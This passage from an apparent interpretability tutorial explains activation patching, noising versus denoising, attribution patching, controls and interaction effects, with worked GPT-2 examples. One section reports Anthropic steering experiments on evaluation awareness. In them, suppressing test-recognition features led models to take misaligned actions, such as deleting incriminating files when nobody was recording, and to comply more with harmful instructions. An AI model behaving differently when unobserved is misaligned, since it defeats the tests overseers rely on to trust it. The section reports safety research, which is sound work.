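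Closed models can also limit how their reasoning is replayed. Claude Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in blocks that the user sends back with the next message. If a researcher edits an earlier tool response and sends back the reasoning that came after it, the API returns an error by default. To avoid this, the researcher can edit the latest tool response instead, or drop the later reasoning. The blocks also work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. If another laboratory replays the conversation from an unlinked account, the API removes the blocks and the request still succeeds, so the replication could run without the original reasoning and without anyone noticing. An optional setting lists the removed blocks.

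### How to compare conditions on a hosted model

Without exact reruns, a researcher can still arrange the experiment so that changes at the company affect both conditions equally.

1. Write down the full model name, every setting and the complete input, and turn off any option that lets another model answer refused requests.
2. Send treated and untreated requests in pairs, close together in time, and pick at random which goes first.
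3. Spread the pairs over several days and times of day.
4. Send a fixed set of control prompts throughout the experiment.
5. Save every raw output with its date and time, including errors and refusals, and any token probabilities or fingerprint the company provides.
6. Repeat the main result on a model with open weights.

Suppose a model refuses 20% of requests without a new instruction and 30% with it. Halfway through the experiment, an update raises both rates by 10 percentage points. A researcher who runs all the requests without the instruction before the update, and all those with it afterward, will compare 20% with 40% and report a 20-point effect, twice the real one. If the researcher instead runs the requests in pairs, one with the instruction and one without, with half the pairs before the update and half after, the averages are 25% and 35%, and the estimate is the correct 10 points.

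Pairing can't correct for an update that changes the effect itself. If the instruction raised refusals by 10 points before the update and had no effect after it, the pairs would give an average of 5 points, which is true of neither version. If the outputs are dated, the researcher can split the results at the update and see the difference. Randomizing the order within each pair also matters, because some services store the beginning of a prompt for reuse and may treat the second request differently from the first.

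Control prompts show when to split the results. Some should test something close to the behaviour under study, because *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) found that after an update, targeted tests can reveal problems that don't appear in overall scores. If the API returns token probabilities, the one-letter method costs almost nothing. Otherwise the researcher has to compare sampled answers, which takes many more requests. If a prompt gets a "yes" about half the time, a shift of less than about 10 percentage points could be chance, even with 200 answers before a suspected change and 200 after it.

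For the last step, the researcher should download the open model and run it on a machine they control, because a company that hosts it may change how it runs. The researcher can then hold the batch and the random draws constant, and other laboratories can repeat the experiment for as long as they keep the files. If the effect appears in both models, it is unlikely to come from one company's servers. If it appears only in the closed model, the two models may differ, or something at the company may have caused it, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

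## Activation patching, step by step

A researcher who runs a model on their own machine can overwrite any activation during a forward pass and let the computation continue from the new value. The difficulty is choosing that value. Setting a head's output to zero, as in the "Paris" example, shows that the head affects the answer, but not what information it contributes. *Activation patching* instead replaces the activation with its value from a run of the same network on a slightly different prompt.

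*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the advantage of patching over zeroing with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The activations behind that answer carry the facts that the text is in English, that its subject is the Colosseum, and that it states a location. Zeroing an activation removes whichever of these facts it carries. Copying the activation from a run on "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but keeps the landmark, while copying it from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language.

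### The indirect-object example

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. Researchers call one *clean* and the other *corrupted*. They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one matches a position in the other.
2. Run the network on the clean prompt and store its activations.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
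4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean value and let the run continue.
5. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every component of interest.

Suppose the clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The corrupted prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", so the answer becomes "John". The outcome is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", with invented values:

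| Run | Logit difference | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.5 | 33 to 1 for "Mary" |
| Corrupted | -3.0 | 20 to 1 for "John" |
| Corrupted, with one head's clean output | 1.0 | 2.7 to 1 for "Mary" |

Researchers usually rescale the result so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means a full return to the clean one:

recovered fraction = (patched - corrupted) / (clean - corrupted) = (1.0 + 3.0) / (3.5 + 3.0) = 0.62

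Patching this one head's output therefore moved the answer 62% of the way back. The fraction is negative if a patch makes "John" even more likely.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, applied the procedure to the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only a patch at the second mention of a name restored the right answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt without passing through the tokens in between. The experiment showed where the information about which name appears twice is located, but not how the network uses it. The heads in those layers could be passing on the result of a check for repeated names, or the name itself for later layers to check.

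A single pair of prompts can also give misleading results, because "John" is a more common word than "Mary". Nanda found that a constant in GPT-2 small raised the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", a third of the typical logit difference of 3. Repeating the experiment with the names swapped and averaging the results cancels this offset.

Several groups developed versions of the technique under different names. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) classifies it as a variant of *causal mediation analysis*, which Jesse Vig and colleagues applied to gender bias in language models in 2020. Geiger and colleagues call it an *interchange intervention*. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced *causal tracing*, which corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to its *embeddings*, the vectors that represent the tokens at the network's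 input.

### Patching clean values in or corrupted values in

The worked example uses *denoising*, which copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the clean answer. *Noising* copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to keep the answer. If noising the same head lowered the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.2, the drop of 1.3 would be 20% of the 6.5-point gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

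A head can score 62% in one direction and 20% in the other without any mistake in the experiment, because the effect of each component depends on the activity of the others. Nanda considers sufficiency the stronger evidence, since an experimenter can break an answer in many uninteresting ways. Heimersheim and Nanda instead recommend choosing the direction that suits the question.

### How to corrupt the prompt

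A patch can reveal only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the indirect-object prompt, each of which locates different components. In the table, the first two names come from the opening clause, and the third names the person who gives the drink.

| Names in the prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, John (clean) | |
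| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and whether it came first or second |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not its place, since it is second in both prompts |
| John, Mary, Alice | How the network registers that a name appears twice |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Every component that the task involves |

Researchers recommend small changes for exploring, because these narrow down what each component does. A wide change is better for confirming a finished explanation. The experimenter patches corrupted values into every component that the explanation leaves out, all at once, and checks that the network still gives the right answer.

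Zhang and Nanda compared swapping a word with adding noise to its embedding. They first tested factual recall, with 145 pairs of prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Meng and colleagues had proposed that GPT-2 XL retrieves such facts in the feed-forward networks of its early and middle layers. With noise, Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped words, the peak hardly stood out. Across their tests, the peak was 2 to 5 times as high with noise as with swapped words. On some arithmetic problems, however, swapped words gave sharper results in another model, GPT-J.

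They then turned to the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified a *circuit* for this task, a set of heads that carry it out together. Its *name movers* copy a name from the prompt to the output. *Duplicate-token heads* respond to the repeated name, and *S-inhibition heads* reduce the name movers' attention to it. *Negative name movers* lower the logit of the right answer, and *induction heads* continue repeated patterns.

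Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts and patched one head at a time. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The table shows how many heads of each type they found.

| Corruption and outcome measure | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate-token (of 2) | S-inhibition (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction (of 2) |
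|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Swapped name, logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

No combination found more than 8 of the 13 heads. The choice of words to corrupt mattered more than the method. When Zhang and Nanda replaced both names in the opening clause instead of the second "John", almost every method found all three name movers. Patching may therefore miss important heads, so trying several corruptions is worth the extra runs.

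With noise, head 10 in the first layer also appeared to hurt performance, whereas Wang and colleagues had good evidence that it helps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the head because the network's training included no such inputs. They recommend swapping words whenever a suitable replacement of the same length exists. If the noise is slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing for a patch to restore.

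### Logit difference or probability

The logit difference has two advantages over the probability of the right answer. First, the subtraction cancels the effect of any component that raises every name's logit equally. Such a component makes "Mary" more probable but doesn't affect the choice between "Mary" and "John". Second, the logit difference is close to a sum of the individual components' contributions, because each component adds its output to the residual stream. A component that adds 2 to the logit for "Mary" raises the logit difference by 2 in any prompt. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the same change can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

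Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the swapped-name experiment, the corrupted runs gave the right name an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 points. A head needed a drop of about 2.7 points to count as found, and the negative name mover that the table shows as missed lowered the probability by only 2.2 points. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.05%, too low for this measure to detect either negative name mover. They found both only with the logit difference.

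The choice of measure also affected their results on factual recall. For each layer, they patched the feed-forward networks of five neighbouring layers at every token position, then compared the effects at the subject's last token with those at its middle tokens. With swapped words, the total effect at the last token was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so changing the measure alone changed which position seemed more important.

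The logit difference also has a serious weakness: a patch that only damages the network can score well. Suppose a patch removes all information about the names and leaves the two logits equal. The logit difference is then 0, and the recovered fraction is (0 + 3.0) / 6.5 = 0.46. The head's score of 0.62 is much less impressive when compared with 0.46 than with 0.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately, to see whether the right one became more likely or the wrong one less likely. Even then, the probability of "Mary" can rise merely because that of "John" falls, since all the probabilities must add up to 1. Using three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt is a stronger safeguard. Nothing in the prompt then favors "Mary" or "John", so the corrupted logit difference is near zero, and a patch that only damages the network raises it very little.

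Accuracy, or the rank of the right answer, suits a final test of whether the model still does the task, but it misses every effect too small to change the top answer. KL divergence compares the patched and clean distributions over all tokens, so it catches changes in either direction, including many unrelated to the task. Computing a measure takes almost no time compared with a forward pass, so Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict.

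### Zero, an average or a value from another input

If a prompt has no natural counterpart, or the question is only whether the network uses a component, an experimenter can ablate the component in a single prompt. *Zero ablation* sets the component's output to zero, *mean ablation* sets it to the average over many inputs, and *resample ablation* sets it to the value from some other input. If that other input is a corrupted version of the same prompt, resample ablation is the same as noising.

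The choice of replacement value can matter a lot. Suppose one number in a head's output is 10.2 on the clean prompt, 9.8 on the corrupted prompt and 10 on average over ordinary text. Resampling lowers it by 0.4, averaging by 0.2 and zeroing by 10.2. Most of the drop from zeroing comes from removing a constant that later layers may rely on for every input, so a large effect would reveal little about John and Mary.

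Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing an activation with its average slightly more principled than setting it to zero, because zero has no special meaning inside a network. In most situations they prefer patching to both, because it doesn't change what the two prompts share and is less likely to push the network into an unnatural state. As an extreme example, Nanda notes that zeroing the input tokens would certainly ruin the answer, but nobody would learn much from it.

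### From whole layers to single directions

Patching the whole residual stream at one position covers everything the network has computed there so far. This is a good place to start because it takes few runs and shows roughly where to look. An experimenter can then patch single layers, heads or neurons in that region.

Causal tracing often restores several neighbouring feed-forward layers at once, because a single layer may have little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. In GPT-2 XL, with noise corruption and probability as the measure, the joint patch peaked at 1.40 times the sum for groups of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the joint patch may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them. A peak around layer 16 in such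 an experiment is therefore evidence about the group of layers rather than layer 16 itself.

The smallest useful target is often a *direction*, a particular combination of neurons. One common way to find directions is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a long list. Each vector on the list is a *feature*, which researchers label by looking at the texts where it is most active. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the experimenter replaces the activation h with

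h + ((s - h) · v) v

where s is the activation from the other run. The dot product measures how far apart the two activations are along v. If s reaches 4 along v and h reaches 1, the patch adds 3v and leaves everything at right angles to v as it was.

### Patching one path between two components

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed value. *Path patching* lets the change reach only one of them. This distinguishes two arrangements that look the same in ordinary patching. In one, head A influences the answer only through a later head B. In the other, A influences the answer directly, while B also reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching A or B changes the answer in both, but patching the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second.

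To test the path from A to B, the experimenter uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. They take the stream that B reads in the clean run, subtract A's clean output and add A's corrupted output:

new input to B = z - a + a'

Here z is the clean stream, and a and a' are A's clean and corrupted outputs. Every component between A and B keeps its clean value, so the only change in B's input comes directly from A. The experimenter calculates what B outputs from this input, puts that output into a new clean run and lets the run finish. Any change in the answer must come from A's direct effect on B.

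### A faster estimate from gradients

Patching takes one forward pass for every activation it tests. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. *Attribution patching*, which Nanda developed while at Anthropic, estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one *backward pass*. The backward pass calculates the *gradient* of the outcome, which is how fast the outcome would change with a tiny change in each activation. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes and is roughly 30,000 times as fast in this example.

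For each activation, the estimate is

effect ≈ sum of (clean value - corrupted value) × gradient at the corrupted value

with the sum running over all the numbers in the activation. The formula treats the network as if its slope on the corrupted prompt stayed the same all the way to the clean value. That works for short distances. Suppose the outcome depends on an activation x through the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^-x), and the corrupted value is -4. The slope there is 0.0177. If the clean value is -3.9, the estimate is 0.0018 and the true effect is 0.0019. If the clean value is +4, the estimate is 0.14 and the true effect is 0.96, because the curve is almost flat at -4 and much steeper in the middle.

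Nanda tested the estimates against real patches on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They were accurate for the outputs of single heads and for most whole layers, but not for the residual stream, where a patch replaces everything at once, or for the first feed-forward layer. That layer seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and there are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so moving gradually from one to another has no clear meaning. The method can also flag heads whose effects would cancel out in a full patch.

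These errors matter less if the experimenter uses the estimates only to choose which components to check with real patches. A false alarm then takes one extra forward pass to rule out, but the experimenter may never check a component whose effect is wrongly estimated to be near zero. Attribution patching is also unsuitable for studying how several patches interact, because it assumes that everything else in the network stays fixed.

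### Controls for the code and for the conclusion

The first control is to patch a run with its own activations. In the worked example, the experimenter would store the head's output from the corrupted run and write it back into another corrupted run. The result should be -3.0 again, down to the last bit. If it isn't, the patching code has altered the run, perhaps by storing the activation in fewer digits, writing it to the wrong position or changing the shape of the batch.

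A self-patch can't reveal everything. If the code reads and writes head 6 when the experimenter meant head 5, the output will still be unchanged. Two further checks have known answers:

- Copying the clean residual stream at every position of one layer should give exactly the clean result, 3.5, because later layers have no other input.
- Patching any position before the changed word should have no effect at all, because the two runs are still identical there.

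Both checks require runs that repeat exactly. Otherwise the experimenter can expect agreement only within the noise floor.

Passing these tests shows that the code works, but not that the head helps identify indirect objects. To test that, the experimenter can also patch components that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, ideally chosen before seeing any results. If unrelated heads in the same layer also recover around 60%, the original score is not evidence of a special role. Zhang and Nanda's rule of two standard deviations makes a similar comparison, though a few heads with very large effects raise the standard deviation and can hide moderate effects.

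Another control replaces the patch with a random change of equal size. The experimenter subtracts the head's corrupted output from its clean output and measures the length of the difference. They then add a random vector of that length to the corrupted output, and repeat with many such vectors. If these often work as well as the real patch, the patch's effect comes from disturbing the network, not from the information in the clean value.

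This control is fairly easy to pass. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to any direction the network uses, so it may have little effect even when it is large. Random features from a sparse autoencoder are a harder test, because the network's activations do vary along those directions.

### Suppressing the signs that a model is being tested

Safety researchers have used interventions of this kind to study *evaluation awareness*, a model's capacity to recognise that it is being tested. A model may behave well in a test because it has recognised the test. Making the prompt look more realistic changes many other things too, so researchers can instead keep the scenario identical and change an activation to suppress the signs of evaluation awareness.

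Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such an experiment, which began with 14 vectors. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". During training, four of these ten had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. The remaining four vectors came from pairs of opposite prompts. For example, Anthropic subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario." from those for "The following is a fictional scenario."

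Anthropic used *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the activations instead of copying a value from another run. The team steered away from each vector in turn, at every token position. Too little steering has no visible effect and too much makes the text incoherent, so they adjusted the strength by trial and error and excluded incoherent responses from the analysis.

In the main test, Anthropic ran the model at temperature zero on 100 artificial scenarios in which it could do something wrong, such as delete evidence while nobody was recording its actions.

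| Condition | Responses with misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Steered away from a vector related to evaluation awareness | Mostly 0 to 5%, at most 8 to 9% |
| Steered along random features of equal size | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, no steering | About 11% |

Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more than 80% of the time that the scenario looked like a test. Each of the 14 vectors made such remarks less frequent. Ten random features also reduced them, but by less, so part of the drop came simply from disturbing the model's activations. The misaligned actions are better evidence, because none of the random features produced any.

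In one scenario, company emails revealed that the model had been sharing the firm's techniques with students, and during a maintenance window it could delete the files without leaving a record. The unmodified model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When steered away from the vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Evaluation awareness may therefore affect behaviour even when the model writes nothing about it.

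The random control does not fully cover the file-deletion example, which used one of the four prompt-pair vectors. Those vectors varied in length, whereas Anthropic gave the random features the same length as the ten autoencoder features. The steered model also deleted the files without any reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when models misbehave in these tests. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering might simply have weakened the model's reasoning. Some vectors might also combine evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, though neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels refer to good or bad conduct.

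Results varied with the scenario and the version of the model. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the final Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few percent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4 without steering. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4. In longer simulated conversations, steering made the final model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but the model did not start pursuing harmful goals unprompted.

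Steering measures the effect of suppressing a feature, but it doesn't test whether natural variation in that feature matters. To test this, Anthropic took ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios from the earlier version and measured the four features that had grown in training. Among responses that never mentioned a test, the features predicted misalignment weakly, but better than chance. Evaluation awareness, at least as these features measure it, therefore explains a small part of the difference between good and bad responses.

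Experiments on later models have given similar results. Those in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects elsewhere, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic says the model might be more willing to assist misuse in real conversations than in tests, or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, and again lists more cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts, but little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, Anthropic found "only modest behavioral effects" from evaluation awareness, although the model mentioned being tested far more often than its predecessors.

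Anthropic has published less about the effect of evaluation awareness in its newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Another model judged, from readings of Mythos's internal activity, that evaluation awareness shaped a real choice in 43% of test conversations, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But the card has little or nothing on how behaviour would change without that awareness. A judge's reading of one run can't show this, since the model might have made the same choice anyway. Rerunning the same scenarios with the relevant vectors suppressed, and with random features of equal size as a control, would give a direct estimate.

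Outsiders can do this with open models but not with Claude. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) located directions related to test awareness in several open reasoning models and steered towards and away from them. Steering changed how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models, so the percentages for Claude Sonnet 4.5 don't reliably predict the effect in other models.

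## Reading a patching score when components depend on one another

In the indirect-object example, denoising one head moved the logit difference by 4.0, but noising the same head moved it by only 1.3. Both comparisons were perfectly matched, but the rest of the network was processing the corrupted prompt during denoising and the clean prompt during noising.

### Two toy networks

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the problem with an imaginary circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. Suppose each component is either on (1) or off (0), and that A and B are on for the clean prompt and off for the corrupted one.

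In the first network, C switches on if either A or B is on. Noising A leaves B on, so the output stays at 1 and A scores 0. Denoising A switches C on in the corrupted run, so the output rises from 0 to 1 and A scores 1.

In the second network, C needs both A and B. Noising A switches C off, so A scores 1. Denoising A leaves C off because B is still off, so A scores 0.

For comparison, the table adds a third network whose output is half of A plus half of B. The interaction is the noising score minus the denoising score.

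| Network | Clean run | Corrupted run | Clean run, A corrupted | Corrupted run, A clean | Noising score | Denoising score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Each adds half | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

B gets the same scores as A. Someone who used only noising on the first network would conclude that neither component matters, although switching off both would destroy the answer. The scores also aren't shares of the effect, because in the first network the two denoising scores add up to 200% and the two noising scores to 0%. In the second network, these totals are reversed.

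### The interaction in a noising score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out what the two kinds of patching measure in a transformer. Let a be the clean prompt and a' the corrupted one. M is the component under study, and M(a) and M(a') are its outputs on the two prompts. Y is the outcome measure, such as the logit difference, and four runs supply its values:

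- Y(a) is the outcome of the clean run.
- Y(a') is the outcome of the corrupted run.
- Y(a, M(a')) is the outcome of the clean run with the component's corrupted output patched in.
- Y(a', M(a)) is the outcome of the corrupted run with the component's clean output patched in.

Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*, or PIE, and noising measures what the paper calls the *natural indirect effect*, or NIE:

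PIE = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')

NIE = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction:

INT = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

So NIE = PIE + INT. For the head in the indirect-object example, INT = 3.5 - 1.0 - 2.2 - 3.0 = -2.7. Adding this to the PIE of 4.0 gives the noising score of 1.3.

These terms come from research on cause and effect in medicine and social science. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that gives patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The indirect effect through aspirin is what would happen if doctors withheld the drug but gave each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken while on the drug. Doctors can learn that amount only by giving the patient the drug, after which the patient is no longer untreated. A network can process both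 prompts, so denoising carries out this procedure exactly.

The names are confusing because Pearl used "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for the quantity that Vaidyanathan and colleagues call "pure". A reader who finds an "NIE" in a paper needs to check whether the patched run started from the clean or the corrupted prompt.

### Why the two scores usually differ

A component adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries the outputs of earlier layers and of other heads in the same layer. If h is the component's output and r is everything else in the stream, later layers receive r + h. A patch changes h but not r, so noising measures the effect of changing h when r is clean, and denoising measures it when r is corrupted.

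The two effects are equal if later layers respond equally to a change in h whatever r is. Later layers contain steps such as the softmax and normalisation, whose response to one input depends on the others, so h and r usually interact to some extent.

Suppose the outcome is simply (r + h)². Multiplying out the four terms gives

INT = 2 × (change in r) × (change in h)

If r + h is 1 on the corrupted prompt and the clean prompt raises r and h by 1 each, the denoising score is 2² - 1² = 3, the noising score is 3² - 2² = 5, and the interaction is 2. If the clean prompt raises each by only 0.1, the scores are 0.21 and 0.23, and the interaction is 0.02. The interaction falls from 40% of the noising score to 9% because it depends on the product of two small changes.

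Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for smooth networks. The interaction is at most the size of the change in h, times the size of the change in r, times the greatest curvature (how quickly the slope changes) of the later computation between the four runs. If the later computation is linear over that range, its curvature is zero, so the interaction is zero however different the prompts are.

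### How large the interaction is in practice

The team scored every attention head in several models in both directions and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
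| Indirect object | The names are swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Indirect object | All the names are replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Indirect object | All the names are replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a range of years | The starting year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Completing a range of years | The starting year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Most heads have little effect on any one task, so part of the disagreement may be in how the two scores order heads that hardly matter. But the scores also differ for the most important heads. The next table gives average effects on the logit difference in GPT-2 small, over 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts with all the names replaced. L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

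| Head | Role | Denoising score | Noising score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | -2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | -0.473 | -1.558 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | -1.614 | -1.249 | 0.365 |

Head L9H6 ranks second of 144 by denoising and 142nd by noising. Restoring its clean output in a corrupted run strongly favours the right name, yet corrupting its output in a clean run slightly improves the answer. Restoring a name mover helps even when nothing else in the network favours the right name. In a clean run, other heads also favour that name, and backup heads can make up for a missing name mover.

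The induction and duplicate-token heads show the opposite pattern. They only influence which name in the prompt the name movers copy. When the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, it contains no "Mary" to copy, so restoring one of these heads has almost no effect. A researcher who ranked heads by denoising alone would miss nearly all of these heads.

Choosing more similar prompts makes the noising and denoising scores agree, but it can also hide part of the circuit. L5H5 has the second-highest noising score of any head when all the names are replaced; when the names are only swapped, none of the four induction heads, including L5H5, is in the top 26. Close agreement between the two scores is therefore not evidence that an experiment has found the whole circuit.

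Artificial test models are also unlikely to reveal the problem, so a method could do very well on them and still misrank the heads of GPT-2. Researchers often check patching methods on networks made with Tracr, a program that turns short pieces of code into transformer weights, so the right explanation is known in advance. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an interaction of less than 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each variable of the code in its own part of the residual stream, and most operations read only one variable that the corruption changes.

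### When removing more does less damage

Interactions between groups of heads can be just as large. The full indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, including the backup heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of those 26 with their values from the corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs of prompts, replacing all the heads lowered the logit difference less than replacing only those in the circuit.

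The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference, and whether they help with the task depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they seem to help. It raises the logit difference by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so in that case their net effect favoured the wrong name.

*A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) argues that interactions, which statisticians often treat as a nuisance, can describe real biology. In one of its examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. If the inflammation heals once the reflux stops, it is dangerous only while the reflux continues. The second toy network has the same structure, with reflux and inflammation as the two components. Radiation damage, by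 contrast, can cause infertility even after the exposure ends. In a neural network, a large positive interaction can similarly show that a head works only when other parts of the network supply something it needs.

### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces two problems with patching to the old philosophical idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened.

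The first problem is *overdetermination*. Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither of them broke it. The first toy network has the same structure. Noising one component at a time would miss both causes, but denoising would find them.

Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet found such a case in a large language model. When several components do similar work, each usually adds a little, so patching one still has a measurable effect. Whether an experiment detects that effect depends on the outcome measure. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models that take both images and text respond when an image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating a group of 21 heads changed some of the model's answers, and in 85.5% of those cases ablating any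 one of the heads alone left the answer unchanged. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%. Yet ablating single heads reduced the original answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, so these heads look redundant only if one counts changed answers instead of measuring logits.

That doesn't remove the problem entirely, because two components can each push a later one close to its maximum, so losing either one makes little difference. Researchers also tend to keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold, and Mueller points out that this turns a graded measurement back into a yes-or-no test.

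The second problem is that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have been safe without it.

A network with two lines of arithmetic does the same thing:

B = A

output = B - A

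Component A can affect the output both directly and through another component, B. Even if changing A by 1 changes B by 1, and changing B alone by 1 changes the output by 1, changing A may have no effect on the output because its direct effect cancels its effect through B. Mueller expects such cases to be common in real networks, where information can take many routes around any one component. The output is more likely to depend on A if every route from A to the output passes through B, but usually only something as large as the whole residual stream meets that condition.

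A component can therefore be essential to an intermediate result and still score close to zero on the final answer. One published circuit described how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. It included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into this feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome instead of the logits, and found features that respond to particular numbers in layer 0, to lists of numbers in layer 1, and to increasing ones in layer 2. The search also turned up features for citations in square brackets, which probably reflect the texts used and not how the model counts.

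### What to report

A paper should report the noising score, the denoising score and the interaction for each important component, along with the outcomes of the clean and corrupted runs. Those two runs are the same for every component, so testing both directions adds one patched run per component. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that means 290 forward passes per pair of prompts instead of 146.

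The interaction is the difference between two effects, so their rounding errors can add up. With a noise floor of 0.02, each effect could be off by 0.02 and the interaction by 0.04. Exact reruns remove this uncertainty, but not the variation between prompts. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompts was larger than its average, so the spread is worth reporting too.

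| Noising score | Denoising score | Possible explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | About the same | The component makes its own contribution | Repeat with other prompts |
| Near zero | Large | Other components can replace it | Noise it together with components that have a similar role |
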